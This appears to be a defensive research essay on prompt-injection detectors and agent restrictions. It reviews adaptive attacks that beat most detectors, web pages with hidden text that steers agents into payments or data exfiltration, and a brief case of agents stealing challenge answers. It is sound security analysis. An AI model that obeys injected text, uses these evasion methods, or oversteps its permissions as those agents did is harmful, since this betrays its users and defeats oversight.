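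False alarms are likely when the user asks the assistant to follow someone else's instructions. If she tells it to do whatever her manager's email says, those instructions are legitimate, but they are in the mailbox in both runs. If the model also obeys them in the run without her request, it will trigger an alarm.

The second run also roughly doubles the computing required. A company can do both runs at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait twice as long, but an agent that takes 40 steps still needs about 40 extra calls to the model.

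### Checking each step against the request

The alternative is to check whether each step serves the user. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such a check in *The Task Shield*. A language model extracts the instructions from each new message, including tool outputs, along with any tool calls the assistant proposes, and judges whether each one contributes to what the user asked for. If one doesn't, the software alerts the assistant and lets it continue with the original task instead of ending the session.

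With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 13 of the benchmark's 629 attacks succeeded (2.07%), and the assistant completed 69.79% of its users' tasks while under attack. In another study, a GPT-4o agent that was stopped at every alarm from a text classifier completed 32% of its tasks. Letting the assistant continue therefore seems to matter a good deal, although the two studies differ in other ways.

This job is easier in AgentDojo than in a real mailbox because AgentDojo's attackers mostly want something unrelated to the user's task, such as a bank transfer during a request about a calendar. Session B is harder, since sending a summary is a natural next step after writing one. The 2.07% also excludes false alarms. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, AlignmentCheck, a judge of the same general type, raised few false alarms on AgentDojo when it ran on Claude but many on AgentDrift.

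*AlignSentinel* (2026) addresses one cause of false alarms. Many detectors treat any instruction in a tool output as an attack, although harmless documents often contain instructions. AlignSentinel separates inputs with no instructions, inputs whose instructions fit the intended task, and inputs whose instructions conflict with it, and counts only the last group as attacks. The classifier uses the model's attention weights, so it doesn't rely on the output of a second model, which hostile text could influence. But, like a probe, it requires access to the model's internals.

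Sorting instructions by whether they fit the task helps with the manager's email, but not when an attacker writes an instruction that fits. If a user asks her assistant to "deal with" her inbox, she has authorised almost anything a message might plausibly request, so a judge has no narrower request to compare the action with.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents' task was to solve hacking challenges, and stealing the answers was one way to solve them. A judge that checked only whether each step contributed to the task could have approved the theft. It would also have to check whether the agent was allowed to take that step, which is hard because people rarely write down everything they forbid. Claude Code's auto mode does check whether an action goes beyond what the user wanted, but it still missed some of the real cases in Anthropic's test.

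For sessions A and B, the most reliable check is to show the user the message and the address and ask whether to send it, because she knows what she asked for. But asking before every message will interrupt all the sessions like A, and people who approve the same request many times a day tend to stop reading it. A company could ask only about messages to new outside addresses, or limit what the agent can reach so that it needs to ask less often.

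Planted bait avoids the need to judge intent. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. A tripwire is typically a fake password or file that no legitimate task needs, so an alarm triggered by its use is almost always real. In the email case, a fake password in the mailbox could expose an assistant that had been told to collect passwords, but not session B, where the attacker wanted only the summary.

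### Injections in the wild

Injected text is much easier to count than hijacked agents. Khodayari et al. and Google both found prompt injections on the public web, but neither search could show how many agents followed them.

There is much less evidence of successful attacks on companies. Reddy and Gujral write that there had been no confirmed real-world breaches from prompt injection before EchoLeak, and EchoLeak was a demonstration of a flaw that Microsoft patched before the details became public. Microsoft could probably look for earlier victims more easily than most companies, because the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services. If a company's assistant had sent the data by email instead, the company would have to find that email among all the ones its employees had asked the assistant to send.

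The known cases are therefore likely to be a biased sample. Researchers publish the attacks they invent, and intruders who make thousands of failed attempts get noticed. An attacker who needed only one search and one message, as in session B, could succeed without appearing in any count. This also makes a detector's precision hard to calculate. A company can measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic, but it has no good way to find out what share of that traffic is hostile, because it may not have noticed every hijack.

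## Tests with attackers who adapt to the detector

A company that can't count its hijacked sessions has to judge its detector by tests. Most published detection rates come from fixed sets of attacks, written by people who didn't know which detector would be tested. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the detector. Researchers who tested detectors with adaptive attacks got past nearly all of them, including some that had stopped every attack in a fixed set.

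### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a detector

A detector with a 99% detection rate on a fixed set missed one text in a hundred. A real attacker can keep trying, and only one attempt has to work. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting past the detector, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* wordings gets past is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

If each wording of an attack has an independent 1% chance of evading the detector, the chance that at least one evades it is 63% for 100 wordings and 95% for 300. The odds of a successful attack are lower because the agent must also obey the text, but an attacker can raise them by learning from each failure. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through.

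Fixed test sets also become outdated, because they contain attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers have since trained on many of those attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a score on such a set as robustness to "a frozen distribution", but real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to it.

Attackers succeed more often when they get more tries, even if the defence stays the same. In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent operating a computer, with all safeguards on. Attackers succeeded 8% of the time with one try and 50% with unlimited tries.

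### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published tests of twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Six were detectors. Four of these, ProtectAI v2, PIGuard, Prompt Guard 2 and Google's commercial Model Armor, classify text. The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, run a model on the suspect text and check how it behaves. The remaining six defences changed the agent's instructions or trained the model to resist attacks.

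In the main automated test, a search program had up to 800 tries at each scenario. A language model wrote new versions of the attack using feedback from earlier tries, including the detector's score and verdict. The table shows results for five detectors protecting an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template. The median number of tries excludes scenarios where the search failed.

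| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but failed against most of the adaptive ones. PIGuard resisted the adaptive attacks best, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many tasks as it did without a detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would resist even this well if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

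The results for a second model, GPT-5 Mini, show that testing with a fixed attack can be misleading. The standard template never hijacked the model, even with no detector, so any detector tested with that template would have had a perfect score. The adaptive attack hijacked the same unprotected model in 75% of scenarios.

On an agent built on Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and in 95% when the attacker did. The researchers tested DataSentinel separately, against an attacker who wanted the protected model to do a different job from the one it had been given. The model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. For each of the six defences that were not detectors, the best adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on at least one model.

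Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who did not know whether a defence was in place. Both people and the search program attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the program succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

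The researchers deliberately made these attackers powerful. They wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, so they did not limit the computing an attacker could use. Few vendors would give an attacker their detector's score after each try, but anyone can get the score from an open classifier by downloading the model.

### Nine detectors on web pages

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on attacks that had adapted only to the agent, because no detector was running during the search for attacks. The search was done by MUZZLE, an automated system that looks for ways to hijack web agents, which are agents that operate a browser. It found 44 attacks on four simulated websites, with results such as a deleted code repository or a stolen password.

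The researchers then gave nine detectors a set of observations, meaning the page contents an agent receives at one step. The set had 109 clean observations and 817 that contained an injection. The detectors' developers had reported nearly perfect results in their own tests.

| Detector | Injected observations flagged | Clean observations flagged | Attack text flagged on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
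| ProtectAI v2 | 89.5% | 98.2% | 55.7% |
| DataSentinel | 32.2% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 22.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 15.8% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 59.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.3% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Llama Guard | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged clean observations more often than injected ones. The length of web pages probably explains much of this, because the software split each observation into segments of 512 tokens and used the highest score. In Zhuowen Liu's tests, the same classifier flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. If it flagged each segment of a clean web page independently at that rate, it would flag 98% of pages with 11 segments.

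In tests with MUZZLE's attacks, which only had to persuade the agent, Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost the same share of clean and injected observations, so its alarms were almost useless for telling them apart. It had done much better on Liu's AgentDojo attacks, most of which openly tried to override the agent's instructions.

The Llama Guard models are general safety filters for conversations, so their low detection rates on web pages are less surprising. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, also found that chat-safety classifiers did poorly on injections planted in an agent's surroundings. Llama Guard 4 caught 59.5% of MUZZLE's attack texts when it scanned them alone, but 14.3% when they were inside a page. A company might do better by scanning each comment on a page separately. It would first have to measure false alarms, since Syros and colleagues did not test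 the detectors on harmless comments scanned by themselves.

The 817 injected observations are weaker evidence than 817 independent ones would be, because the researchers made them by inserting 79 attack texts into 31 recorded observations. There were only 109 clean observations, so a zero in the third column is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 3%.

### Changing one thing at a time

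MUZZLE and *The Attacker Moves Second* differ in their agents, websites, attackers and goals, so a gap between their results could have many causes. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that changes one part of the set-up at a time. A tester might change the model, for example, and keep the task, the tools and the attacker's goal the same. Any change in the success rate then has only one likely cause. Salbego leads the red team, which attacks systems to test them, at ClawSecure, a company that sells security for AI agents. He is also its founder and chief executive, so he has a commercial interest in how dangerous these attacks appear.

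Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, isolated the effect of the number of rounds an attacker gets by keeping the 21 scenarios, the attackers, the defenders and the scoring the same. When they counted only the first round, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded, so a one-round benchmark would have made all these defenders look nearly perfect.

Adaptive attacks are harder to hold constant than fixed ones because the text changes with each target. A tester can fix the number of tries and the program that writes the attacks, but the program may suit some targets better than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how the security company Gray Swan tested the Beam model with Shade, an AI attacker it had trained against Claude models. Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions from the point where the attack came in. If Shade succeeded less often against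 Beam than against Claude, Beam might be more robust, or Shade might just have learned Claude's weaknesses. The report therefore warns against comparing models on these results.

### Whether real attackers adapt

Companies that rely on detectors can reasonably argue that most attackers are less determined than these researchers. Most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were copies of a few templates. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

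This is a good argument for using a detector against text left on a web page for any passing agent, but a weaker one for a company with something valuable to steal. The researchers who found EchoLeak, for example, got past Microsoft's classifier. Attackers are already targeting agents for money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

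Adapting an attack also takes less skill than it once did, because a program can reword it. Attackers who now copy a template may switch to such a program once detectors block the template. The share of attackers who adapt today is therefore a poor predictor of the share who will once detectors are common.

### What a detector costs the attacker

A detector can be worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the detectors in the table raised the median number of tries per successful attack from 13 to between 20 and 46. That increase hardly matters to an attacker who automates the tries. PIGuard added 33 tries per success, but it also cut the number of tasks the agent completed for the user by nearly half.

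Some results from the human contest are more encouraging. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. On one version of GPT-5, however, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. With Prompt Guard 2 in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Since the detector can't have helped the attackers, it is more likely that the share rose because contestants earned more for shorter attacks and kept resubmitting trimmed versions of ones that worked. The share therefore depends partly on how people played.

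Narrow detectors, such as Anthropic's weapons filter, can cost human attackers far more effort.

Extra tries also give the defender more chances to notice an attack. In the contest that NIST analysed and Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* describes, contestants made about 30 failed attempts for each success. They had to hijack the agent without its user noticing, so the user would have been little help. But a company that logged 30 suspicious emails from one sender could block that sender before the next email arrived.

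This works only if the attacker practises on the company's own agent. Syros and colleagues assume that attackers will instead run a copy of the agent on their own machines, where the company can't see the failures. Anyone can download the open detectors in these tests, and an attacker could buy a subscription to a commercial one. An attack that works on the copy may fail on the real agent, which has different instructions and data, but the company may see only a handful of attempts.

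A detector is easier to defend if it runs only on its developer's servers, because attackers have to send their attempts to the developer, which can look for accounts that trigger many alarms. Davies and colleagues' automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers triggered many alarms while searching for a jailbreak, but the finished jailbreak was hard to catch in a single conversation. To catch such an attack, the developer would have to monitor whole accounts over time, and an attacker could try to evade this by spreading the attempts over many accounts.

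### Retraining on the attacks that got through

Developers can also add successful attacks to the training data. This helps against people who copy attacks from one another.

Defences that train the protected model can also fail against adaptive attacks. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. Its developers reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, but 96% of adaptive ones did. StruQ, another model trained on known attacks, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Circuit Breakers, which was also trained on known attacks but targets jailbreaks, failed in every case in its test.

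Researchers had learned the same thing earlier with image classifiers. Training on a fixed collection of manipulated images gave little protection against new ones. Training worked better when a program kept generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier, but it protected mainly against the kinds of attack the program produced. DataSentinel's developers trained it in roughly this way, using a simulated attacker, and a stronger attacker still beat it. Adding attacks to the training data can also make over-blocking worse, as it did for PIGuard.

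### Two detectors that each miss 20%

If one detector isn't enough, a company can add another. Suppose that each of two detectors misses 20% of attacks and that an attack fails if either one flags it. The share that gets through is

share missed by both = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so 40 of 1,000 attacks get through. If both miss the same attacks, 200 get through. If the second misses half of what the first lets through, 10% get through, or 100 attacks.

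Two text classifiers built on the same encoder and trained on the same public attacks will probably make many of the same mistakes. A text classifier and a judge that examines only the agent's actions are more likely to make different mistakes. In either case, two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless inputs will together flag up to 2%.

Even if the detectors' errors are independent, the 4% is an average over a fixed set, while an adaptive attacker looks for texts that both detectors miss. Someone trying wordings at random would need 25 on average to get past both, compared with 5 for one. The second detector helps, but a search program can easily try that many wordings. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

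Small tests can also make a stack of detectors look better than it is. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of stacked defences, ran 40 attacks in each test condition and notes that even if none succeed, the true success rate could be as high as 8.8%. A stack that lets 4% of attacks through would block all 40 about one time in five.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A company can also assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text. These restrictions don't depend on recognising an attack.

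Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) designed a system called CaMeL for this purpose in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works in three steps:

1. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never receives text from outsiders.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an amount. It cannot call any tools.
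3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks the data against rules that the company has written.

CaMeL can distinguish the two sessions whose tool calls were identical. If the user asks for a summary of her mail, the program has no step for sending anything, and no email can add one. If she asks the assistant to send the summary to her accountant, the program includes that step and takes the address from her contacts. If she asks it to pay an invoice, the criminal's account number would still reach the payment step, but the software would have a record that the number came from an outsider's document, and a rule could require her approval.

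With CaMeL, an email could still put a false statement into the summary, because the second model has to read the email to summarise it. Someone also has to write the rules so that the agent doesn't ask for approval too often.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL caused a modest drop in the share of tasks an agent completed, from 84% to 77%, or about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost fewer tasks with Prompt Guard 2 on the same benchmark, but nearly half with PIGuard and ProtectAI v2. An assistant with open-ended work would probably lose more tasks with CaMeL. If a user asks it to do whatever her manager's email says, CaMeL's first model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email.

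Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests because the attack could not succeed in most of the scenarios they had chosen. In these systems, an outsider's text does not influence the plan, so rewording it makes no difference. They add that such systems suit only some kinds of tasks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline that needs no special software. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

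- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have a person supervising it. The rule closely resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property is broader and includes actions such as deleting files. Willison thinks the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest part to remove.

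The email assistant has all three properties. It would be useless without access to private mail, and blocking mail from strangers would stop it summarising a message from a new client. The company could instead let it send mail freely until it opens a message from outside, then require approval for anything it sends in the rest of the session. The assistant could still handle internal mail without approval, while a detector checks that mail for the occasional hostile text pasted in by a colleague.

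An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Even with no private data to leak, an agent that reads a public forum and can reply there might post scam links, one of the attacks MUZZLE found.

Limits can also have gaps, as in a flaw Willison describes in Salesforce's agents. The agents could load images only from an approved list of web domains, but the registration of one listed domain had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the links its agents could produce, which closed that route however an attacker worded the injection.
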